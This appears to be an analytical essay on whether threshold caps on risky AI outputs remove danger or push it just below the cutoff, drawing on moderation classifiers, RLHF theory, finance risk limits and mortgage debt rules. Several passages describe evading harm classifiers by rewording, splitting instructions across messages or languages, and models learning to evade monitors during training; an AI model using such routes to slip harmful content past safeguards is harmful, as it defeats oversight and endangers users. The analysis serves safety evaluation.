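# Threshold caps on high-risk AI outputs: do they remove danger or move it below the cutoff?

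## What a threshold cap is and what can happen around it

A threshold cap is a rule that limits risk by acting only on cases whose risk score exceeds a set value, the cutoff. Suppose a company runs a chatbot and uses a second program, a classifier, to score each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful it appears before the user sees it. If the score is above 0.8, the system blocks the reply and shows a short refusal instead; otherwise, the user sees the reply unchanged. A lender may use the same kind of rule, turning down every applicant whose debts exceed a fixed share of income.

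Such a rule is attractive because it should deal with a few dangerous cases and leave everything else alone. Testing this means asking whether the cap makes the most dangerous outputs rarer, whether it pushes behaviour to just under the cutoff, and whether it changes the ordinary outputs that it should not touch. No study found so far tests all three on one AI system. The evidence comes from theory, field studies of cutoffs in lending and elsewhere, and experiments on language models, each of which answers one or two of the questions.

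Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 replies in a day and that, with no cap, 9,800 score below 0.3, 150 between 0.3 and 0.7, 30 between 0.7 and 0.8, and 20 above 0.8. The 9,800 are the chatbot's typical behaviour, the outputs that make up most of what it produces and score far below the cutoff. The 20 are the tail, the rare outputs with the highest risk. The counterfactual distribution is the full spread of scores as it would be without the cap. Any claim about what a cap did is a comparison with that distribution. A company that keeps the chatbot's drafts from before the filter can measure this distribution directly, at least if users behave as they would without the filter. Researchers have to estimate it for borrowers who already know the rule, or for a model that was trained under it.

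### The score and the harm it stands for

A risk score estimates how dangerous something is, but products differ in exactly what they estimate. OpenAI's moderation models sort text and images into categories such as violence and self-harm, and its documentation defines the score as the model's confidence that the content belongs to the category. It gives the example of a single frame from a war film, which scores above 0.8 for violence. The chatbot's rule would stop that frame, though few people would call it dangerous. A refusal can also trigger a flag because it discusses the harmful subject of the request. OpenAI therefore tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. It also warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model, so the strictness of a 0.8 cutoff may change over time.

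The probability that an output is harmful is also different from how severe the harm would be. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to the filters that developers can switch on for the Gemini models, gives the examples "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, but a reader might well find the second more severe. The filters in that guide block on probability alone. The version for Google Cloud customers scores both probability and severity from 0 to 1, and its default method uses both scores, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. In a sample request on the same page, a developer tells the model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The reply gets a harassment probability of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31, and the strictest setting blocks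 it, although it seems unlikely to have harmed anyone.

Errors of this kind matter more when a cap depends on the score. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) examined the harm scorer from an earlier training method, Safe-RLHF. A user had asked how a character in a novel could realistically pick a lock, and the reply was that this is not realistic without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. The older scorer gave this reply a harm score of 0.80, while the scorer that Pandit and colleagues built gave it 0.05. They attribute the error partly to trigger words such as "lock picking" and partly to training on pairs of replies, where the scorer must rank one reply as more harmful even if both are harmless. They chose these examples to criticise a rival method, so the examples show that such errors occur but are weak evidence of how often.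 Pandit and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which a harmful reply passes because it avoids the trigger words. A cap based on such a scorer can therefore block harmless replies and let harmful ones through, and the number of replies it stops is a count of high scores, which may differ from the number of dangerous replies.

### Three places where a cap can act

The simplest place to apply a cap is the output, either once it is finished or as it appears on the screen. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter from the AI company Anthropic that reads a reply token by token (a token is a word or part of one). At every token, the filter estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the system halts the reply once the estimate exceeds a threshold. This is an example of blocking, in which a refusal or another safe default replaces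 whatever exceeds the cutoff. A system can also use resampling, drawing new replies until one falls below the cutoff. Blocking increased refusals in ordinary use. On real traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, Sharma and colleagues measured a rise of 0.38 percentage points, or 38 more refusals per 10,000 requests, including both warranted and unwarranted refusals.

A cap can also act inside the model, before any text exists. As a language model processes words, it computes long lists of numbers at each of its layers. These are its activations, the intermediate results from which it works out the next word. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with many dimensions and look for directions in that space that correspond to traits of behaviour. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction that tracks how close a model is to its default role of helpful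 assistant, as opposed to some other character such as a ghost or a trickster. A model that drifts far from the assistant end is more likely to give harmful replies. Their rule for keeping it in place is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the assistant direction, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h reaches along that direction, and τ is the cutoff. If the reach is at or above τ, the second term is zero and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to bring it up to τ. For example, if v has length one, the cutoff is 5 and the reach is 3, the rule adds 2v. This is a form of clipping, which sets any value beyond a cutoff equal to the cutoff. Lu and colleagues call the method activation capping, but the formula sets a floor because the danger on this axis is at the low end.

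To choose τ, the researchers took 912,000 samples in which the models either answered as themselves or played assigned roles, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the reach. The 25th gave the best trade-off between safety and ability. With the rule active at several layers at once, harmful replies to jailbreaks (prompts designed to talk a model out of its safety training, here by assigning a persona) fell by nearly 60%, while scores held up on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In its own summary of the work, Anthropic puts the reduction at roughly 50% and says that the method intervenes only when activations leave their normal range. That last description is a little generous, because the average for ordinary assistant replies is also at about the 25th percentile of this mixed sample, so many of them presumably fall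 below the cutoff and receive a small push. The benchmark results suggest that the push reduces ability only slightly, but they don't show whether everyday replies read the same as before.

The remaining place is training. In reinforcement learning a model produces replies, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards whatever earns more. A cap in training subtracts reward when a harm score passes a limit. Pandit and colleagues use the objective

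average reward − λ · max(average harm − d, 0)

where d is the limit and λ is a fixed weight on the penalty. The penalty is zero until the average harm exceeds d. The word "average" makes a large difference. Take 99 replies that score 0.05 and one that scores 0.99: their average is about 0.06, so a limit of 0.1 would bring no penalty at all, although one reply in the batch is nearly as bad as the scale allows. Pandit and colleagues say openly that their rule does not work reply by reply, and argue that a limit on the worst single reply would make training brittle. Their cap therefore restrains the general level of harm and puts no direct limit on the tail.

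Training can also work without a hard cutoff. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method OpenAI used for GPT-5 that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation earns no reward however helpful it is, and a borderline one loses only part of its reward. Because the reward doesn't drop from full to nothing at a single value, there is less to gain from landing just to one side of a cutoff.

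### What can happen to the dangerous replies

The company hopes the cap will replace the 20 replies above 0.8 with refusals and leave the other 9,980 replies unchanged.

But the 20 may instead end up just below the cutoff. The system might rewrite a draft until it passes, or a user who is refused might reword the request until they get an answer. Relocation means altering an output just enough that its score passes. If this happens to all 20, the number of replies between 0.7 and 0.8 rises from 30 to 50. The extra 20 are bunching, which means more cases just inside a cutoff than there would be without the rule. The original 30 don't count, since they would have been there anyway. A large number of replies near the cutoff therefore isn't evidence of bunching unless we know the counterfactual distribution, which is how the scores would be spread without the cap.

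Risk can also move from the capped measure to something the classifier does not score, which is called substitution. A user might get the same dangerous instructions in five harmless-looking pieces over five messages, or in a language the classifier handles badly. Substitution may not show up in the scores, because each of the five pieces looks like typical behaviour.

Finally, a cap may make ordinary replies less useful without reducing their already low risk scores. The filter may block help with a student's chemistry homework, or training may make a model vague and evasive about medicines in general.

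These results can occur together. Of the 20 replies, 12 might become refusals, 5 might score 0.75 and 3 might reach the user in pieces, while 40 harmless requests are needlessly refused. A company that only counts replies above 0.8 would see the count fall from 20 to zero, just as it would in the result it hoped for.

Bunching does not prove that a cap failed, though, because an answer can also land near the cutoff by becoming less dangerous. Under the safe-completions policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, a request close to the limit can get a high-level answer instead of a refusal. A question about the tactics of car thieves, for example, gets a broad overview of commonly known methods. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The model with safe-completion training was safer on dual-use prompts, those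 with both legitimate and harmful uses, and across their experiments the remaining failures were less severe. This evidence comes from the company that designed the method, and it concerns graded penalties rather than a hard cap. Still, if a harm classifier scored such high-level answers, many could plausibly fall a little under the cutoff.

Replies that keep the same instructions but swap out a few alarming words would produce the same pile below the cutoff. The scores used to enforce the cap cannot distinguish these replies from safer ones. Telling them apart requires either a held-out scorer, meaning a judge of risk that nobody used to set or enforce the cap, or a record of what happened afterwards.

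### What lending can and cannot tell us

Such records are the main reason to look at lending. Lenders score applicants, apply hard cutoffs, and later learn who repaid, whereas chatbot operators seldom find out what a user did with a reply. With lending records, a researcher can count the loans just inside a limit and check whether they went bad more often.

The possible results carry over quite well. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income, and an applicant stands at 42%. She may borrow less, which lowers the risk in fact as well as on paper. The loan officer may find some overtime pay to count as income, which brings the ratio down and leaves her debts as they were. Or she may take the smaller loan and borrow the rest from a relative, whose loan the lender never sees. All three put her just inside the limit. (With credit scores the direction reverses, since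 a high score means low risk, and bunching appears just above the minimum.)

The comparison is weaker when it comes to who adapts to the threshold. Borrowers and loan officers know the rule and want to pass it. *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting* (2024), a statistical methods paper, distinguishes settings where people cannot fully control their measured value from settings where they can choose which side of a threshold to land on. When people can choose, some standard methods for comparing cases on either side are no longer valid, and researchers study the bunching itself.

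A fixed model behind a filter does not adjust to the cutoff in this way. Google states that its filters do not directly influence the model's behaviour and give it no feedback when they block a response. Given the same requests, the model will still produce about 20 drafts in 10,000 that score above 0.8 and about 30 that score between 0.7 and 0.8. Blocking alone does not cause its scores to bunch below the cutoff, so a study of mortgage applicants is a poor guide to its behaviour.

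Other parts of the system may still adapt. Users can learn which wordings get through, and a rewriting step can search for the smallest change that passes. A model still in training can adapt to the score. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors when training penalises what the monitors detect. In these cases someone or something again gains by passing the cutoff, which makes the experience of lenders much more relevant.

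## What theory predicts when outputs are capped

Developers specify exactly what they want a model to maximise during training. They usually start from a reference model that already writes fluent text, then reward the model being trained for replies that people prefer and penalise it for moving away from the reference. This objective determines what the best possible model looks like with and without a cap, so we can use it to predict how a cap would affect outputs in the tail, outputs just under the cutoff and typical behaviour.

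### The best model under a hard cap

The penalty uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For two distributions p and q over the same outputs y, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

where the sum runs over all outputs. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has a divergence of 0.37 from a fair coin, using natural logarithms. If p ever produces an output that q never produces, the divergence is infinite.

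For a given prompt, the training objective is

average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the price of moving away from it. The model that maximises this is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for output y and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this as an updating of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. It also shows that maximising the objective amounts to minimising KL(π‖π*), the divergence from this ideal model.

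Now add a hard cap, so that the model may never produce an output whose risk score s(y) exceeds the cutoff τ. Let q be the share of the ideal model's outputs that exceed it. For the permitted outputs, define

π_cap(y) = π*(y) / (1 − q)

and let π_cap(y) be zero for all the others. Any model π that obeys the cap then satisfies

KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π_cap) + log( 1 / (1 − q) )

The last term is the same for every such model, so the best choice is π_cap, which makes KL(π‖π_cap) zero. The capped optimum is therefore the uncapped optimum conditional on the output passing the cap. Forbidden outputs have probability zero, and the probability of every permitted output is multiplied by 1/(1 − q).

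*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same optimum by giving every unsafe reply a reward of minus infinity, which makes exp(r/β) zero. The proof requires that, for each prompt, the reference model gives safe replies a total probability above some fixed minimum. This condition fails if the model answers a certain request only with dangerous text, because there are no safe replies to make more likely.

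Suppose the chatbot with 20 replies in 10,000 above its cutoff were such an optimum. Then q is 0.002, and each permitted reply becomes 0.2% more likely, whether it is just below the cutoff or as harmless as a recipe. In this ideal case, the cap removes the tail without pushing replies towards the cutoff, and typical behaviour is almost unchanged.

### Four operations on the same scores

The other ways of enforcing a cap give different results, and an example shows by how much. Suppose the reference model's risk scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that reward equals the score. Reward might rise with the score if users like specific answers and the scorer rates them as riskier. If β is 2/3, training moves the mean to 1.5 and leaves the standard deviation at 1. Without a cap, 30.9% of the trained model's outputs exceed the cutoff of 2, and 19.1%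 score between 1.5 and 2.

| Operation | What happens to the 30.9% above the cutoff | Share of all outputs scoring 1.5 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | A refusal replaces each one; permitted outputs keep their probability p(y) | 19.1% |
| Resampling | The system draws again; permitted outputs rise to p(y)/(1 − q) | 27.7% |
| Clipping | Each score s becomes min(s, τ), so all of them sit at exactly 2 | 50% |
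| Relocation | Each output y becomes a similar output y′ that scores between 1.5 and 2 | 50% |

Resampling is the only one of these operations that reproduces the capped optimum. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) prove in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that drawing from a model until an output satisfies a constraint gives the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original, among all those that always satisfy the constraint. That divergence is minus the logarithm of the share of drafts that pass. Here 69.1% of drafts pass, so the divergence is 0.37, the same as between the two coins.

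Resampling raises the share in every band below the cutoff by nearly half, including the band between 1.5 and 2. The share between 1 and 1.5, for example, rises from 19.1% to 27.7%. Under relocation, the share between 1.5 and 2 grows to 50%, while the share between 1 and 1.5 stays at 19.1%. A band just below the cutoff that grows faster than its neighbours is therefore better evidence of relocation than a large count there.

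The choice of baseline matters even more. Training alone raised the share of outputs scoring between 1.5 and 2 from 4.4% to 19.1%. The cap with resampling then raised it to 27.7% by scaling up everything below the cutoff by the same factor. An analyst who has no scores from the trained model without its cap might instead compare 27.7% with the reference model's 4.5% under the same cap, and mistake the sixfold difference for a pile-up caused by the cap.

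Equal scaling can still produce heavy bunching below the cutoff if training pushes hard enough, even when nobody alters outputs to make them pass. If β is reduced to 1/4 in the same example, the uncapped mean moves to 4 and 97.7% of outputs exceed the cutoff. With the cap, 73% of outputs score between 1.5 and 2, compared with 1.7% without it. The cap raises the probability of every permitted output by the same factor, about 44, but most of the permitted outputs that the uncapped model produced were already close to the cutoff. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the limiting case, in which the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the reference model can produce as β approaches zero. If reward rises with risk, those responses under a cap are the ones right at the cutoff.

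### Why a real network misses the optimum

The derivation assumes that training can set each output's probability freely. But a language model produces all its replies from one set of parameters, so a change that makes instructions for picking a lock less likely may also affect advice on calling a locksmith. The equal factor is then no longer guaranteed, and training experiments are needed to determine how far the change spreads.

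Training also cannot remove an output completely. A language model gives every possible next token some probability at each step, and Kim, Thonet and colleagues point out that standard fine-tuning never brings any of these probabilities to exactly zero. They also prove that if P ≠ NP (the widely held conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than to check), then for some models and constraints, no efficient token-by-token model has the ideal capped distribution.

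Deleting forbidden tokens as the model writes guarantees compliance but distorts the proportions of the replies that remain. Suppose half of all replies begin with A and half with B, and that a forbidden word follows A 90% of the time and never follows B. Of the replies that naturally avoid the word, only 9% begin with A. If the system instead removes the word from the options at the second step, half of all replies still begin with A, and they all get endings that the model would otherwise have produced after A only 10% of the time.

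Kim, Thonet and colleagues therefore combine training with resampling. They first train a model to approximate the capped optimum, then draw from it until an output passes. Write g for the capped optimum, a′ for the trained approximation and g′ for what the user finally receives. Their central result is

KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) − log(acceptance rate of a′)

Both terms on the right are zero or more, so bringing the trained model closer to the ideal tightens the bound on the distortion in the final output and on the number of wasted drafts. The tests used texts that had to contain given strings and stories that had to turn from a negative opening to a positive ending. Neither requirement is a safety rule, but the same mathematics applies to any constraint that a program can check.

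The training objective can also break the equal factor, independently of the network's limits. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. In practice, both often lose probability. *C2-DPO* traces this to the KL penalty, because the DPO loss also follows from a version of the problem that applies the penalty only to replies in the training data, and the optimum of that version tends to lower both. The lost probability has to go to replies outside those pairs. A developer who uses DPO to suppress dangerous replies should therefore check which other replies became more likely.

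### When the score is wrong

The analysis so far assumes that the score measures danger perfectly. Suppose instead that true harm follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the score equals true harm plus a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. An output is harmful if its true harm exceeds 2, and the cap stops it if its score exceeds 2.

Of 10,000 outputs, about 228 are harmful. The cap stops 368 outputs, of which 166 are harmful and 202 are not. It therefore catches 73% of the harmful outputs and lets the other 62 pass. Fewer than half of the outputs it stops are harmful because far more outputs lie a little below the harm cutoff than above it, so even small errors cause the cap to stop many harmless ones.

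These figures assume that errors fall at random. Optimisation against the score makes them worse because it selects for errors in one direction. Suppose a request is so dangerous that every possible answer has a true harm of 2.5. A single answer passes only if the scorer underrates it by at least 0.5, which happens 16% of the time. A user who tries ten wordings, each with its own independent error, gets at least one answer through with a probability of 82%. (Errors on similar wordings are probably related, so in practice ten attempts would gain less than this.)

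Resampling runs into the same problem without any effort from the user. If every draft has a true harm of 2.5 and the system keeps drawing until one passes, it will take about six drafts on average and then deliver a harmful answer that the scorer happens to underrate. This happens when Kim, Kim and colleagues' condition fails and there are no safe replies to draw. A system that refuses after two or three failed drafts is safer in this case.

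If dangerous detail earns reward and the penalty depends only on the scorer's rating, training over millions of replies can favor those whose danger the scorer misses. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the same failure for rewards, where training without a KL penalty can collapse onto a narrow set of replies that exploit the reward model's errors. A stronger KL penalty limits how far a model can search for such errors, because the penalty grows as the model moves away from the reference model, but it does not correct the scorer.

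### Limits on the average, on VaR and on CVaR

Many training methods replace the hard cap with a limit on average cost, which is easier to compute. *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, with its penalty on average harm, is one example. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that the optimum under such a limit is the one for an adjusted reward

r(y) − λ · c(y)

where c(y) is the cost of an output and λ is a price that reflects how strict the limit is. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) proves that a developer can reach this optimum in two steps, by training for reward first and then for safety. In both cases the limit makes costly outputs less likely, but it forbids none of them.

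In the earlier example, suppose the average risk score is limited to 1. The optimum is then a normal distribution with mean 1, and 15.9% of outputs still score above 2. A hard cap at 2 with resampling gives almost the same average, 0.99, with no outputs above 2. The average limit lowers the share of outputs between 1.5 and 2 from 19.1% to 15.0%, so it produces no bunching there. But it also changes typical behaviour. It reduces the odds of an output that scores 1 relative to one that scores 0 by a factor of 1.65, though both are far below the danger line. The hard cap leaves those relative odds unchanged.

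Finance has two further measures that deal with the tail directly. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that is exceeded with only a stated small probability. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which banking regulators call expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases. Each of the three gambles below has a stated probability of a loss and otherwise loses nothing.

| Gamble | Average loss | 1% VaR | 1% CVaR |
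|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 1,000 with probability 0.9% | 9 | 0 | 900 |
| Lose 10 with probability 2% | 0.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Lose 1,000 with probability 0.05% | 0.5 | 0 | 50 |

A rule that limits 1% VaR to 5 permits both the 0.9% and the 0.05% chance of losing 1,000, but rejects the gamble that can lose only 10. The large losses are too rare to affect 1% VaR, so both gambles would still pass if the loss were a million. A limit of 1 on the average loss rejects the 0.9% chance of losing 1,000 but permits the 0.05% chance. A limit of 20 on CVaR rejects both and permits the small loss, which is probably the result most people would want.

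If a company promises that at most one reply in a thousand will score above 0.8, it has adopted a value-at-risk (VaR) rule. The promise limits how often replies exceed the cutoff, but not how bad those replies can be.

### What managers do under a VaR limit

A VaR limit can also change which risks people choose to take. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) worked out the best strategy for an investment manager who must keep final wealth above a floor with a probability of at least 1 − α. There is no restriction when α is 1, while an α of 0 requires the manager to stay above the floor whatever happens, which is called portfolio insurance. Values of α between 0 and 1 give VaR limits.

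In the model, the manager can buy protection against each possible state of the market. The best strategy divides these states into three groups. In good states, the manager invests much as an unrestricted investor would. In moderately bad states, the manager buys just enough protection to finish at the floor. The manager leaves the worst states, which have a total probability of exactly α, unprotected because they cost the most to insure and the rule allows failure with that probability.

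Final wealth therefore bunches at the floor, with a gap just beneath it and a tail of losses below the gap. Those losses are larger than they would be without the rule, because paying for protection in the moderately bad states leaves less wealth in all the others. If the market is close to the boundary of the worst states as the deadline approaches, the manager's best strategy is to take more risk by holding more shares than an unrestricted investor would, in the hope of getting back to the floor.

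The increase in the worst losses is modest, however. Basak and Shapiro calculated losses under standard assumptions about preferences and prices, for a range of risk aversion, time horizons and limits. In the worst states, a manager under a VaR limit lost 1% to 10% more than a manager with no limit. The common warning that VaR limits make disasters worse is correct in this model, but the more important failure is that the limit doesn't protect against them.

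Their remedy limits the expected size of losses below the floor, measured at present value. A manager under this rule still loses most in the worst states but buys some protection there, and loses less than an unrestricted investor. In many realistic cases, losses in the worst states were two to ten times as large under the VaR limit as under this remedy, although the two were nearly equal with high risk aversion and a short horizon. Wealth still bunches at the floor under the remedy, so bunching occurs both under a rule that enlarges the tail and under one that shrinks it.

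Later models qualify these results. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) allowed prices to jump and found that the manager moves towards full portfolio insurance, which eases the problem of larger losses. Basak and Shapiro had also predicted that managers under VaR limits would make falling markets more volatile. But Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg found in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* that such managers tend to reduce volatility, though with undesirable effects in some cases.

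The result also depends on the manager's budget, which has no real counterpart in a language model. If the trained model with 30.9% of outputs above 2 must reduce that share to at most 1%, the derivation used for the hard cap also gives the optimum here. Every output above the cutoff becomes less likely by the same factor, about 31, and every output below it becomes more likely by a common factor of its own. The average score among outputs above 2 is still 2.64. Severe violations stay equally common relative to mild ones, because the model has no fixed budget that would leave less for preventing severe violations when it prevents mild ones. The main lesson from finance for the tail of an AI system is that limiting how often violations occur does not limit how severe they are. Whether the limit makes severe cases worse depends on what the system has to give up to comply.

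Banking regulators eventually gave up VaR as the basis of their market-risk rules. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, had introduced capital requirements for market risk in 1996, and the financial crisis of 2007–09 showed that they were too weak. The committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) explains that the VaR measures ignored losses with a probability below 1%. Banks therefore had an incentive to hold positions that looked safe in normal conditions but carried large tail risks. A 2009 revision added a VaR for stressed markets but still ignored these losses. The framework published in 2016 replaced both measures with expected shortfall, the average of the worst 2.5% of losses.

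The Committee describes the new measure as roughly equivalent to the old 99% VaR. For normally distributed losses, the new measure is 2.34 standard deviations and the old one is 2.33. The gap grows when extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution implies, so the change mainly affects banks whose losses have heavy tails.

The same note describes a clear case of substitution. The older rules applied one set of capital requirements to assets that a bank meant to trade and another to its other assets. Because the division depended on the bank's own intentions, a bank could move an asset to whichever side required less capital. The 2016 framework restricted such moves and added a charge equal to any capital saved. Improving the risk measure on one side would not have solved the problem, because a bank could still move the asset to the other side.

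Expected shortfall is harder to check than VaR. In *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant*, the mathematician Paul Embrechts argued that the Committee should keep VaR because nobody can properly check forecasts of expected shortfall against later results. To check VaR, a bank mostly counts the days when losses exceed the 1% level, which should be two or three in 250 trading days. To check an average of extreme losses, it also needs to know their size, and it has only a few of them to work with. An operator who wanted to limit the average severity of a chatbot's worst replies would face the same shortage of data.

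### Relocation at a cost

In the earlier table, relocation moved every output that had been above the cutoff. In practice, some cases are too far from the cutoff to be worth moving. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each case. Contestant sees the rule and may change a case x into another case y at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so Contestant gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance. Contestant therefore changes a rejected case only if the cost is less than 2, and chooses the lowest-cost change that gets it accepted.

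Contestant could be a chatbot user, a rewriting program or a loan officer. Applying the game to the trained model with a mean score of 1.5 gives a more realistic figure for relocation. Suppose it costs 4 to lower a score by one point. Outputs up to half a point above the cutoff are then worth changing, so those between 2 and 2.5, or 15.0% of the total, move to just under 2. The 15.9% above 2.5 are too far from the cutoff to be worth changing, and the system still blocks them. The share between 1.5 and 2 rises to 34.1%, compared with 19.1% under blocking alone. If changes become easier, for instance because a program can try thousands of wordings, outputs with higher scores also move below the cutoff.

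Jury can respond by making the rule stricter than it needs to be. If the cutoff moves to 1.5, an output that originally scored just under 2 can still be changed to meet it at a cost of less than 2, while one that scored above 2 cannot. The rule now accepts exactly the outputs that Jury wanted to accept. Many outputs bunch at 1.5, and all of them are harmless. Hardt and colleagues show that Jury can find a nearly optimal rule efficiently if the cost of a change depends on separate values for the starting point and the destination. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule is computationally hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) responds to that difficulty by studying rules that are only locally optimal.

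The stricter cutoff makes it harder for harmless cases to pass. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) illustrates this with a test whose true pass mark is 50. Once people can manipulate their scores, the evaluator has to require more than 50, so people who were clearly qualified must make an extra effort to pass. With a chatbot, students and nurses would have to reword ordinary questions about chemicals and drugs. The paper also examines whether a rule that accepts some cases only with a certain probability can do better than a fixed cutoff.

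All of this assumes that altering a case leaves its danger unchanged. Jury is judged on the original case, so accepting a case counts as a mistake if it was bad before the alteration. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with costs meant to reflect the income a spammer loses by changing a message. Their rule was more accurate than a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming. They mention removing a link to malware as a costly change, since it defeats the purpose of the message. A spammer who removes the link to get past the filter has posted a much less dangerous review, but accepting it would still count as an error in the model.

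## Field evidence from limits on mortgage debt

Regulators in many countries limit how much households may borrow to buy a home, usually by capping a ratio. The debt-to-income ratio divides a borrower's monthly debt payments by monthly income before tax. The payments include the new mortgage, property taxes and other obligations such as car loans and child support. A household that earns $10,000 a month and would owe $4,500 of it has a ratio of 45%. The ratio works as a risk score because a household with heavy payments has less to spare if someone loses a job, so it may be more likely to default.

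A limit on this score can reduce the number of high-ratio loans in three ways. Lenders may turn borrowers away, borrowers may take smaller loans, or borrowers may meet the limit by taking on a risk that the ratio doesn't measure, such as spending all their savings on the down payment. Mortgage studies provide good evidence of bunching below a limit and some evidence on defaults. They provide very little evidence on ordinary loans far below the limit, because the main studies use those loans as part of their baseline.

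### The 43% rule in the United States

The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires mortgage lenders to verify that a borrower can afford the payments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau implemented this requirement through the Ability-to-Repay/Qualified Mortgage rule, which took effect in January 2014. A loan counts as a qualified mortgage if the borrower's debt-to-income ratio is 43% or less and the loan has no features such as interest-only payments. This status protects the lender from nearly all claims that it failed to establish the borrower's ability to repay. Lenders may still make loans with a ratio above 43%, but the borrower can then use such a claim to sue or to contest a foreclosure.

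The bureau expected the cost to lenders to be small because it thought few borrowers would sue. It estimated damages of almost $30,000 if a borrower sued within three years and over $50,000 in a foreclosure case, plus legal costs. It expected the average cost across all loans without the protection to equal 0.03 to 0.1 percentage points of interest a year. The rule therefore imposes a modest penalty above its cutoff, whereas the chatbot filter blocks everything above its cutoff.

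Most of the market was also exempt from the 43% limit. The exemption covered loans insured by government agencies and loans eligible for purchase by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The limit therefore applied mainly to jumbo loans, which are too large for the two companies to buy and made up about 5% of the market in 2014.

*Regulating Household Leverage* (DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon, 2020) used the cutoff to estimate the rule's effect on prices and lending. Jumbo loans above 43% carried the new liability, while jumbo loans below it and exempt loans on both sides did not. A 2019 draft of the paper describes data on about 1.2 million 30-year fixed-rate loans for home purchases between 2010 and 2015, including more than 140,000 jumbo loans.

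The study estimated the effect on interest rates with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Before 2014, average rates on jumbo loans above and below 43% were usually within 5 basis points of each other. When the rule took effect, rates above the limit rose by 10 to 15 basis points relative to those below it. On the average jumbo loan of about $640,000, that adds $640 to $960 in interest in the first year. The increase began at exactly 43% and was about the same at 50% as at 44%. If lenders had simply become more wary of debt, rates would probably have risen gradually with the ratio. A further comparison with the exempt loans gave nearly the same result.

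### Loans that vanished and loans that moved

The effect on the number of loans was much larger. In 2013, jumbo loans were about as common just above 43% as just below it. In 2014, there were less than half as many at 44% as at 43%. To find out what happened to the missing loans, DeFusco and colleagues estimated what the distribution would have been without the limit, using the jumbo loans of 2013 and adjusting for changes among exempt loans.

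Of every 100 jumbo loans that would have exceeded 43%, about 65 still did, 20 moved to just below the limit and 15 were never made. The loans never made came to about 2% of all jumbo lending, or roughly $600 million in 2014. The split depends on how far below 43% the researchers look for loans that moved. With other reasonable choices, 19 to 27 moved and 9 to 18 were never made. An early study by Bhutta and Ringo, which used different methods and confidential lending records, generally found a smaller response.

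Most of the change seems to have come from lenders. In 2013, the average jumbo borrower above the limit had a debt-to-income ratio of 45% and a loan of $622,000. If the mortgage was their only debt, they would have had to borrow about $28,000 (4.4%) less to reach 43%. Earlier research on how borrowers respond to interest rates implies that a rise of 10 to 15 basis points would lead borrowers to cut their loans by less than half a percent. DeFusco and colleagues conclude that some lenders left this part of the market.

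The fall was largest among lenders that rely on brokers or other outside firms to collect a borrower's documents. Their share of jumbo loans above 43% fell by about 30 percentage points relative to their share of those below it. These lenders would be liable for paperwork that someone else had prepared, and they could not easily check its quality. A penalty with a low expected cost can therefore stop many loans if lenders cannot tell which loans would expose them to it.

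The 20 loans that moved are harder to interpret because the data record the ratio but not how the borrower lowered it. Some borrowers presumably bought a cheaper home and took a smaller loan. Others may have paid more up front and kept less in savings, paid off a car loan, or found more income that counted toward the ratio.

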